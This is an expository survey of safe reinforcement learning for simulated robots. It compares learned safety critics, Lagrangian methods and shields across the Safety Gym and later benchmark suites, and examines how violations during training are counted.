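# Benchmark Evidence on Learned Safety Critics in Reinforcement Learning

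## What is a safety critic, and what is it compared with?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. It belongs to safe reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn by trial and error without causing too much damage. Researchers have developed safety critics mainly for robots, where an error can mean a fall, a collision or a dropped object, and have tested them mainly in simulation. They usually compare safety critics with Lagrangian methods, which subtract an automatically adjusted penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, and with shields, which check each action against a model of the environment.

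### Reinforcement learning under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward r, and the environment moves to a new state. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, such as the goal, a time limit or a crash. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, written π and now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Since the consequences of an action may arrive much later, most algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a state or, when written Q(s,a), from a state and an action together. The policy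 is called the actor and the value function the critic, as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains. A safety critic is a critic that estimates danger instead of return.

In this scheme, only the reward keeps the agent from harm. A designer can subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe event, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Safety Gym tasks. They argue that a designer cannot know in advance which penalty will produce the required safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy takes no account of what happens during training. They prefer to set a limit on a separate signal, called the cost.

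The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards just described, plus the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost c for every step and a cost limit d, and the problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

E is the average over many episodes under the policy, and Σ is the sum over the steps of an episode. In most of the benchmarks, c is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses discounted sums and allows several costs, each with its own limit. Both versions constrain an average, so a policy with a total cost of 25 in every episode just satisfies a limit of 25, and so does a policy with a total cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the other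 nine.

### The recursion, and a corridor with a pit

The form of safety critic that later work took over comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, who call their method SQRL. They start from very little information: a signal that is 1 when the robot has fallen or dropped its object, and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on that signal would recognise a fall only once it had happened. To give warning in advance, the critic has to satisfy a recursion:

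Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here c is the failure signal for the current state, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor for danger, separate from the one for reward. If the current state is a failure, the second term is zero and the value is 1. Otherwise, the value is the expected value one step later, reduced slightly by γ. The factor (1 − c) reflects the assumption that a failure ends the episode, so nothing after it counts and the value cannot exceed 1.

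Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor with a pit after the fourth cell. Its policy is always to walk forward, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. The agent falls in once, and the training program stores the record and goes over it repeatedly, each time applying the recursion to the values from the previous pass. The first pass changes only the pit's value, to 1. The second raises cell 4 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third raises cell 3 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two more passes bring cell 2 to 0.729 and cell 1 to 0.656, so a single fall is enough to produce a warning four steps before the pit. In real applications, a neural network replaces the list of values, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion.

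Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount factor γ to limit how far back the failure signal spreads. With γ = 0.5, the value in cell 1 is only 0.063. With γ = 1, every cell in the corridor has the value 1, and the critic gives the probability of ever failing. For γ between 0 and 1, the value combines how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. With γ = 0.9, for example, 0.656 can mean a certain fall in four steps or a 73% chance of a fall on the next one.

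The scores depend just as much on the policy. If each cell has a side door through which the agent can leave safely, and the policy takes it half the time, walking on from cell 4 still scores 0.9, but walking on from cell 3 now scores 0.9 × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0) = 0.405. The scores for earlier cells shrink further.

| Value of walking on from | Always walks on, γ = 0.9 | Always walks on, γ = 0.5 | Takes the door half the time, γ = 0.9 |
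| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 1 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| Cell 2 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.182 |
| Cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.405 |
| Cell 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Because of this dependence, a critic that learns from everything the agent has done since the start of training, including its early random behaviour, can overestimate the risk of even a cautious step if reckless steps tended to follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by training the critic on data from a policy that the critic already constrains. In the corridor, once the policy always takes the door in cell 4, the value of walking on from cell 3 drops to 0.

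### Ways of using a critic

A safety critic can serve as a penalty in the policy's objective. The policy then maximises reward minus λ·Q(s,a), where λ is a weight, so it is penalised for approaching the pit as well as for falling into it. The penalty for walking on from cell 2 is 0.729λ, even though nothing bad happens on that step.

A critic can also serve as a filter. SQRL gives zero probability to every action whose critic value exceeds a danger threshold ε, and the agent samples from the rest. With the values in the table's first column, the agent can walk only as far as cell 4 if ε = 0.85, and cannot take the first step if ε = 0.5. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a conservative safety critic (CSC) that also filters actions but is trained to overestimate the probability of failure.

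A high critic value can also trigger a second policy. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a recovery policy takes over when the critic rates the proposed action as too dangerous. A second policy can brake or back away even if the main policy has never learned to, whereas a filter like SQRL's can choose only among actions that the main policy might have taken. Control engineers have a similar arrangement that needs no critic. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a version in which the filter accepts an action if a fixed backup policy could still keep the system out of failure from the state that follows, and otherwise applies the backup policy at once.

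### Lagrangian methods and shields

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a moving price. Write J(r) for the policy's expected return and J(c) for its expected cost. The method looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(r) − λ·(J(c) − d)

and alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier λ and adjusting λ. Suppose the limit is 25 and λ moves by 0.01 for each unit of excess cost. An average cost of 60 raises λ by 0.35, which makes unsafe behaviour more expensive at the next policy update; an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10. In this plain form the only safety information that sets λ is average cost. No component inspects an individual action, and λ rises only after the agent has already incurred the cost. Such methods can converge towards a safe policy, but *ProSh* (2025), a paper on probabilistic shielding, points out that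 they carry no formal guarantee for the training period or for the policy that comes out of it.

At every update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, looks for the best nearby policy whose predicted cost stays under the limit d, instead of carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. Their worst-case bound on the new policy's cost is d + √(2δ)·γ·m/(1 − γ)², where δ is the allowed size of the policy change and m is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times m. Discounted costs of 0 or 1 per step can total at most 100, so the bound gives no information once m exceeds roughly 0.07.

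Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before learning starts, from a formal specification of what must never happen and a coarse model of the environment. The shield then either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action the agent has chosen. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which braking would come too late. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the computation, which marks the unsafe states and then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked one, until there are no more to add. When absolute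 safety is unattainable, a probabilistic shield allows an action if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold.

A shield and a critic both work backwards from disaster. The shield derives the danger from its model, so it needs no examples of failure, but it gives no protection in a state that the model wrongly lists as harmless. The shield's probability is for an agent that acts as safely as possible from then on, whereas the critic's value is for an agent that keeps following the policy the critic evaluates. In the corridor with side doors, a shield lets the agent walk all the way to cell 4 and forbids only the last step, while a critic for the policy that always walks on rates the danger of the first step at 0.656.

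### Where the categories overlap

"Critic", "Lagrangian" and "shield" are loose labels. SQRL and CSC both use a critic to filter actions and also include it in a policy objective with a multiplier. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods and gave four of them, including the one they call Lagrangian relaxation, the same pre-trained safety critic, so their comparison is largely between ways of using a critic. *ProSh* classifies earlier work with a learned safety critic as shielding, and its own guarantees depend on the accuracy of a learned cost critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a critic to predict whether the system will stay safe over a fixed horizon and a filter to adjust the action accordingly. Such a shield depends on the agent's experience, unlike one computed from a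 given model.

The papers build their safety methods on general-purpose learning algorithms, but they do not all use the same one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduces TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces PPO, which gets a similar effect more simply by removing the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduces SAC, which rewards randomness as well as success and reuses stored experience, while TRPO and PPO collect fresh data for each round of updates.

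| Method | Source of the danger estimate | What the method does with it | Learning algorithm in the original paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian, as Ray and colleagues ran it | average cost | adjusts a multiplier | PPO or TRPO |
| CPO | predicted average cost | restricts each policy update | a constrained form of TRPO |
| SQRL | safety critic | filters actions, adjusts a multiplier | SAC |
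| CSC | overestimating safety critic | filters actions, adjusts a multiplier | an update with a TRPO-style limit |
| Recovery RL | safety critic | hands control to a second policy | SAC |
| Shield | model of the environment | removes or replaces actions | any |

The last column matters when comparing accident counts, because an algorithm that reuses its data may need fewer steps to learn a task, which leaves fewer chances for accidents whatever safety method is added. If a SAC-based critic beats a PPO-based Lagrangian method, part of its lead may come from SAC. Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this difference by running every comparison method on SAC.

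### Violations during training and after it

A quadruped that falls in each of its first 500 episodes and never again has a perfect final policy, but outside a simulator the falls would probably have broken its legs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues criticise some earlier methods for becoming safe only once training has converged. This hardly matters in simulation. Ray and colleagues care about safety during training because they expect more training to move into the real world for tasks that simulators model poorly, especially interaction with people.

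An agent that starts with only a failure signal cannot be perfectly safe during training, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that it must fail a few times to learn what failure is. SQRL moves those failures into a pre-training environment where they are acceptable, and Recovery RL learns from violations that its designers collect beforehand.

Papers also use "violation" for three different things. An unsafe step is a time step with a cost above zero. A failure is an unsafe step that ends the episode. A policy exceeds the cost limit when its average total cost per episode, measured over many episodes, is above that limit. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit is 25. A wheeled robot that crosses a forbidden patch of floor for 30 steps and then reaches its goal has taken 30 unsafe steps without a failure, and if that is its average episode, it exceeds the limit. A legged robot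 that topples has one unsafe step and one failure, for a total cost of 1. It could topple in every episode and stay far below the limit, which is why Bharadhwaj and colleagues set their limit as a probability of failure.

The same mismatch affects the recursion. Its factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first unsafe step, which is correct when that step ends the episode. But the episode continues on the forbidden patch, so an unmodified safety critic would assign the value 1 both to a robot about to leave the patch and to one about to stay on it for the next 30 steps.

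## What do Safety Gym and its successors test, and which methods have been run on them?

Safety Gym is a suite of simulated robot tasks in which each unsafe step incurs a cost but does not end the episode. Ray and colleagues released it in 2019 because researchers were testing their methods on different tasks with different scoring, which made the methods hard to compare. Later suites extended its tasks, its code or both. Their authors mostly ran Lagrangian methods and relatives of CPO on them, so the suites offer little evidence about how safety critics compare.

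### Safety Gym

Safety Gym runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that even random movements should not topple it. Safety Gym assigns no separate cost to a fall, although a fall counts as a failure in SQRL.

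Each robot can be tested on three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into a circle. After each success, the environment sets a new target.

Five kinds of element can make a step unsafe. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, although nothing physically stops it. Vases are small blocks that it should not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move around quickly. In the Button task, the wrong buttons are unsafe too. Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which makes 18 tasks with costs and 9 without. On level 1, the robot can hit the single vase in Goal or the single pillar in Push without any cost.

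The simulator draws a new layout for every episode, so a policy cannot memorise a safe route. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The cost of a step is 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so a robot that knocks a vase while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of only 1. The software sets no cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose a limit of 25 per episode for their experiments, which allows a robot to be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million.

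### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is the Goal task on level 1 with the Point robot. At the start of an episode, the simulator scatters the hazards, the harmless vase and the goal over the floor. The robot has no map, only motion sensors and a simulated lidar with separate readings for each kind of object, so it can tell a hazard from the goal. At each step, the policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving. It receives a small reward for each bit of progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it.

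If a robot drives straight to the goal through a hazard and spends 12 steps inside, its cost for the episode rises to 12. The hazard does not slow or damage the robot, which still collects reward on those steps because it is getting closer to the goal. When the robot arrives, the goal moves and everything else stays in place. If the robot then spends 9 steps in another hazard and drives around the rest, it finishes with a cost of 21. A more cautious robot that drives around every hazard finishes with a cost of 0 but probably reaches fewer goals. If these are average episodes, both robots satisfy the limit of 25, and the first is the better solution to the constrained problem because it earns more reward.

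### From Safety-Gymnasium to GUARD

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to MuJoCo was no longer maintained. It kept the three robots and added a racing car and a four-legged ant. Its Circle task rewards a robot for circling at a given radius, but part of that circle lies beyond a boundary the robot must not cross. In the Velocity tasks, simulated runners earn more reward for going faster but incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. Other additions include camera-based tasks on a building site and a race track, and tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. In another task, a pair of robot hands must throw and catch a ball while keeping a finger joint within 10 degrees of its middle position, although the joint can move up to 20 degrees from it.

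Plain PPO, which ignores cost, averaged 944 unsafe steps per episode with the ant, so breaking the speed limit does not end an episode. On PointGoal1 its average cost was 48, so a policy must cut that by about half to meet a limit of 25.

Two further suites appeared in 2022. Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym consists of navigation tasks, and *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes its robots as realistic but limited in variety. The other suite, safe-control-gym, is closer to classical control engineering. Its agents balance a pole on a cart, or stabilise a small quadrotor and fly it along a set path. The experimenter specifies the constraints and can disturb the robot's inputs, state or inertia to test whether a controller stays safe when the robot behaves unexpectedly.

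GUARD builds on Safety Gym's code and adds eight robots, including a drone and two robot arms. In its Chase task the robot follows moving targets, and in Defense it keeps them out of a protected circle. Its most distinctive hazard is the ghost, which moves slowly towards the robot. A robot can keep its cost at 0 among fixed hazards by staying still in a clear spot, but not among ghosts that keep moving towards it. Users can choose whether a ghost blocks the robot or lets it pass through at a cost. Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every method, so an average of 25 unsafe steps, which is acceptable in Safety Gym, violates the limit in GUARD.

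### Graded costs in HASARD and CRAX

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) object in *HASARD* that even the camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium amount to avoiding collisions on a flat floor. They built six tasks on the Doom video game engine, in which the agent sees only a small first-person image. In one task it climbs down a cave without falling too far, and in another it shoots explosive barrels without hurting bystanders. Costs are graded, so a longer fall receives a higher cost.

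Some violations in HASARD also affect the rest of the episode. An agent that picks up too many weapons in the Armament Burden task incurs a cost and moves more slowly, and the hardest level has lethal acid pits. Episodes last up to 2,100 steps. The suite also has hard-constraint versions in which any violation has immediate consequences. These are closer to what the critic papers mean by failure, but the main comparison of methods uses the standard versions, which allow cost up to a budget.

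*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) introduces the newest suite, whose main advance is speed. The simulation runs on a graphics processor and reaches about a million steps per second on a Goal task with the Point robot, while Safety-Gymnasium reaches at most about 20,000 on the same hardware. The complete evaluation took two weeks and would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

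CRAX has eight tasks on three levels. Some are familiar, such as Goal, Push and Velocity. In others, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, a six-legged robot walks with certain feet off the ground, or a two-legged walker places its feet between hazards. Several costs are graded. In Goal, a hazard that the robot can pass through has the cost

c = k · max(0, 1 − x/r)

where x is the robot's distance from the hazard's centre, r is the hazard's radius and k is a constant. A step at the centre costs k, a step halfway out costs half as much, and clipping the edge costs almost nothing. In Safety Gym, all three would cost 1. CRAX also uses a limit of 25, but the same number allows a different amount of time inside hazards.

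If a robot can lose its balance, the episode ends when it falls. In most of these tasks the fall has no cost, and it can make a policy look safer because no more cost can build up after the episode ends. For example, a humanoid that falls in its first few steps has little time to exceed the speed limit. The exception is Pathway, the task with the two-legged walker, where a fall incurs a cost and ends the episode. Pathway is the only CRAX task with a failure as the critic papers define it, and on its two easier levels plain PPO stays under the cost limit even though it ignores cost.

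Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium by training a simulated ant to run in both. For the Safety-Gymnasium runs, they used OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms by Ji's group. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier reached a return of about 3,000 in both suites, with a cost close to 25. They deliberately made CRAX's Goal and Push tasks harder than the originals, so scores on those tasks cannot be compared between the suites, even though the tasks share names.

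### The methods that come with each suite

For five suites, the table lists the safety methods that each suite's creators ran on it. It leaves out algorithms that ignore cost, which shortens some lists considerably. For example, six of the 16 algorithms in Ji and colleagues' library, including PPO and TRPO, ignore cost.

| Suite | Safety methods | Of these, methods that correct an action before the robot takes it |
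| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gym | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO | none |
| Safety-Gymnasium | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, RCPO, CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS; for several agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO | none |
| GUARD | TRPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-FAC, TRPO-IPO, CPO, PCPO, Safety Layer, USL | Safety Layer, USL |
| HASARD | PPOCost, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, PPO-Sauté, P3O | none |
| CRAX | PPOCost, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, PPO-Sauté, P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO; SAC-Lagrangian on four tasks | none |

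Many of these methods are variations on the Lagrangian method. PPO-PID sets the multiplier with a controller that responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. TRPO-FAC trains a network to give each state its own multiplier. P3O raises a penalty weight while the policy exceeds the limit. PPOCost uses the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues argued against.

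Others are closer to CPO. PCPO first updates the policy as if there were no cost limit, then moves it back to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit. CRPO, which has no multiplier, steps towards more reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and towards less cost when it is not. PPO-Sauté instead adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes.

These methods all change the policy during training, and no component checks an action once the policy has picked it. Many of them train a cost critic, a network that estimates the total future cost, but use it only to improve the policy. CSC and Recovery RL also use their critics to check actions before the robot moves.

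The two exceptions are both in GUARD. One, Safety Layer, learns a linear model of how an action changes the cost signal on the next step. It then replaces the proposed action with the closest one whose predicted cost is within the limit. Suppose the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8, the current cost signal is 0.1 and the model predicts that each unit of throttle adds 0.5. The predicted cost is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the limit is 0.3, the layer reduces the throttle to 0.4. The method is poorly suited to a cost signal that is always 0 or 1, because such a signal doesn't change gradually as the robot approaches danger.

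USL, short for Unrolling Safety Layer, looks further ahead. It trains a cost critic Q(s,a) and moves the proposed action a in the direction in which the critic's estimate falls fastest:

safe action = a − (η/Z) · ∂Q(s,a)/∂a

Here η is the step size and Z is a normalising factor. Among the methods in the table, USL comes closest to a safety critic that acts on individual actions. However, USL adjusts the proposed action, whereas CSC and Recovery RL replace it, and USL estimates an amount of cost instead of a probability of failure.

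In GUARD's experiments, both exceptions did well with the robot arms but struggled to learn safe behaviour with the ant. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of approximating cost in robots with many joints. For both methods, the first third of training was a warm-up in which unconstrained TRPO controlled the robot and collected data for the critic. A count of violations over the whole run would therefore include this period, when neither method was protecting the robot.

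None of the five lists includes CSC, Recovery RL, or a shield computed from a model. Such a model is hard to supply for Safety Gym because the layout changes every episode and the robot perceives it only through sensors. Zhao and colleagues restricted GUARD to model-free methods because these need fewer assumptions. CRAX leaves model-based methods to future work.

In the original CPO experiments, Achiam and colleagues trained a network to predict failures and used it to adjust the cost signal. Ray and colleagues, one of whom was Achiam, left that network out of the Safety Gym version of CPO.

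### Comparing safety critics without a standard test

Neither Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who introduced CSC, nor Thananjeyan and colleagues, who introduced Recovery RL, reported scores on Safety Gym's 18 standard tasks. Readers who want to compare either method with a Lagrangian method have to rely on the two groups' own experiments or on third-party reruns, such as those in SafeRL-Kit, a library on which GUARD partly builds.

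Two methods can be reliably compared through a third that both were tested against only if the third performs the same in both papers, even when the tasks are identical. For example, a critic that beats PPO-Lagrangian in one paper may not beat CPO, even if PPO-Lagrangian beats CPO on Safety Gym, because the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian may differ. Ji and colleagues compared their own version with the code released for Safety Gym, and their results suggest that such differences are common. On the Velocity task with a humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of plain PPO's return in their version and 7% in the older one, and both stayed under the cost limit. With FOCOPS on CarButton1, the average cost was 1.2 times the limit in their version and 6 times the limit in the original code.

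To run a safety critic directly on Safety Gym, researchers must decide what counts as a failure. One option is to end the episode at the first unsafe step. The critic's recursion then works as intended, but the cost of an episode can never exceed 1, so a limit of 25 has no effect and a Lagrangian method has nothing to enforce.

The other option is to let the episode continue and drop the factor (1 − c) from the recursion, so that the critic estimates the total discounted cost:

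Q(s,a) = c + γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

With γ = 0.99, a robot on its last step inside a hazard now has a value of 1, and a robot with 30 steps left there has a value of about 26, assuming that neither enters another hazard later. The original recursion gave both a value of 1. But the danger threshold ε must now be an amount of cost, chosen for each task, instead of a probability such as 0.2. Two researchers who make these choices differently will test different algorithms under the same name.

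Recovery RL raises a further problem because it learns from violations collected before training. Ray and colleagues measure safety by the cost incurred from the first step of training. Their protocol has no rule for earlier violations, and leaving them out would favour Recovery RL over a method that starts without such data.

The learning algorithms also differ. SQRL and Recovery RL build on SAC, while the methods run on the suites mostly use PPO and TRPO. In CRAX, a practical reason is that SAC ran at about a third of PPO's speed. But this preference may be a handicap for safety. Ray and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that methods without a memory of past experience, including PPO and TRPO, have to keep running into danger to learn about it, and they recommended work on methods with such a memory. The only one in the table is SAC-Lagrangian, which Tomilin and colleagues ran on four of the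 eight CRAX tasks.

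## How are violations during training counted, and how do Lagrangian methods score?

Researchers count violations in many ways, and the choice of measure can change which method looks safer. On Safety Gym and its successors, Lagrangian methods usually finish training with a cost near the limit. But they often earn little reward, and many exceed the limit for part of training.

### Ten measures, two training runs

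In a hypothetical example, two runs each last 10 million steps (10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps), with the usual cost limit of 25 per episode. In run A, each of the first 2,000 episodes has a cost of 100, and each of the other 8,000 has a cost of 5. In run B, each of the first 9,000 episodes has a cost of 30, and each of the last 1,000 has a cost of 20.

The robot in run A becomes overly cautious and averages 5 goals per episode over the whole run, compared with 12 in run B. Early in run A, the worst episode in each batch includes 80 unsafe steps in a row, but later this falls to 5. In run B, the robot only clips the edges of hazards, and its longest unsafe stretch is 6 steps.

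In the table, C is the total cost of one episode, N the number of episodes and d the cost limit.

| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B | Safer by this measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final episode cost | average C at the end of training | 5 | 20 | A |
| Total violations | sum of C | 240,000 | 290,000 | A |
| Cost rate | sum of C / number of steps | 0.024 | 0.029 | A |
| Successes per violation | goals reached / unsafe steps | 0.21 | 0.41 | B |
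| Safe goal count | episodes that reach a goal with C ≤ d | 8,000 | 1,000 | A |
| Violation rate | episodes with C > d / N | 20% | 90% | A |
| Violation magnitude | average of C − d over episodes with C > d | 75 | 5 | B |
| Maximum consecutive cost steps | average over batches of the largest (longest unsafe stretch / episode length) | 0.020 | 0.006 | B |
| Net excess | max(0, sum of (C − d)) | 0 | 40,000 | A |
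| Cumulative overshoot | sum of max(0, C − d) / (N·d) | 0.60 | 0.18 | B |

Most results tables give the final episode cost, which leaves out violations earlier in training. Total violations and cost rate can rank runs differently only when the runs differ in length. If run B stopped after 4 million steps, its total would be 120,000, half of run A's, but its cost rate would be 0.030.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compare methods by the number of task successes per violation. In their tasks a violation ends the episode, so they count failures, whereas the table counts unsafe steps. The ratio does not reflect scale. A method with 20 successes and 1 failure scores 20, while a method with 2,000 successes and 200 failures scores 10. The ratio is also undefined for a method that never fails. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) proposes the safe goal count, which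 avoids the division but does not measure how bad the episodes it leaves out were.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports how often episodes exceed the limit and by how much as separate numbers, and the two invented runs show why. Run A exceeds it rarely but badly, run B nearly always but slightly. The cumulative overshoot that Tomilin and colleagues use for CRAX combines the two. They compute it from the training curve:

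overshoot = 1 / (d·(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

C(t) is the average episode cost after t steps, and training lasts from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that the excess over the limit, averaged over all of training, was half the limit.

Theoretical papers often add up the excess too, but they differ on whether a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) sums C − d over all of training and sets a negative total to zero. By this net measure, run A has no violation, because its 8,000 cautious episodes cancel the 2,000 reckless ones. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) counts only the positive excesses, which come to 150,000 for run A and 45,000 for run B. The second measure is clearly the right one for a robot that damages things, because safe episodes don't repair the damage from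 unsafe ones.

### The argument for cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend three numbers for Safety Gym: the final policy's return, its episode cost and the cost rate of the whole run. They call the cost rate potentially controversial but defend it because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also think it is right to include cost below the limit, as the cost rate does, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

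The cost rate is also easy to compare with the limit. If the cost rate times the episode length is at most d, the average episode during training satisfied the constraint. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the rate may be at most 0.025. Over 10 million steps this allows

0.025 × 10,000,000 = 250,000 unsafe steps

in a run that counts as satisfying the constraint throughout training. For Doggo, which trains for 100 million steps, the allowance is 2.5 million. Run A passes this test with 240,000 unsafe steps, even though its cost was four times the limit for 2,000 episodes in a row. A test of the final policy alone allows any number of unsafe steps before the end.

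Ray and colleagues admit that the cost rate does not capture oscillation. A run that alternates between episodes with a cost of 0 and a cost of 50 has the same rate as a run with a constant cost of 25, although the unstable one is plainly worse. The cumulative overshoot is 0.5 for the alternating run and 0 for the constant one. They also note that a much longer run can average out a bad start. If run A continued for another 10 million steps at a cost of 5 per episode, its cost rate would fall from 0.024 to 0.0145, but the number of early violations would stay the same.

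Cumulative overshoot has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count unsafe steps while the cost stays within the limit. A run with a constant cost of 24 has zero overshoot but 240,000 unsafe steps. Reporting both measures covers most of what either would miss, but most comparisons of methods report only the final cost.

### Long and short violations

Neither measure distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) illustrate this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* with two paths of similar total cost. On one path the agent takes 8 unsafe steps in a row, and on the other it takes at most 3 in a row. They consider the second path safer, and also more useful for learning because the agent spends its time near the boundary it needs to locate.

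They therefore propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which calculates the average in the table above separately for each third of training. This way, safe behavior late in training cannot improve the score for unsafe behavior early on. They can also restrict the average to the worst batches.

In their experiments, with three seeds each, EMCC and cost rate sometimes rank methods in opposite orders. On Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task with the Point robot, SAC-Lagrangian had a higher cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a lower EMCC. In the worst tenth of batches from the middle third of training, the longest unsafe stretch took up 26% of an episode with SAC-Lagrangian and 77% with TRPO-Lagrangian. On the hardest level of their own Circle2D task, where the goal is the centre of a forbidden disc, CPO and a risk-averse version of SAC had the same cost rate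 of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and risk-averse SAC's was 0.50.

A low EMCC can also be misleading. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values late in training because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden area by a short route. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5, so Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. EMCC is also of little use when a violation ends the episode, as in the original critic papers. The longest unsafe stretch is then always one step, so a fall on step 10 scores 0.1 and a fall on step 500 scores 0.002.

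A memory of past experience was evidently not enough by itself to make training safer. Ray and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that such a memory would help. On all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each of the three SAC-based methods, which have one, had a higher cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which don't. On PointGoal1, the rates were 0.06 for SAC-Lagrangian, 0.05 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.01 for CPO. This comparison is imperfect because SAC-Lagrangian earned a return of about 26 there, while the other two stayed slightly below zero, and a robot that pursues goals meets more hazards.

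### The first Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on all 18 tasks with costs, using three seeds per task, for a total of 270 training runs. They tuned the hyperparameters by hand for each class of algorithm and warned that their results do not represent the best each class can do. With Point and Car, each round of updates used 30 episodes, and a run had about 333 rounds.

The benchmark divides each result by plain PPO's result on the same task, so that results can be averaged over tasks of different difficulty. For the final cost, it uses only the part above the limit. If plain PPO takes 100 unsafe steps per episode on some task, a normalised cost rate of 0.245 means 24.5 unsafe steps per episode, not that 24.5% of steps were unsafe.

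| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate | Return with Point | Return with Doggo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.436 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.0 |
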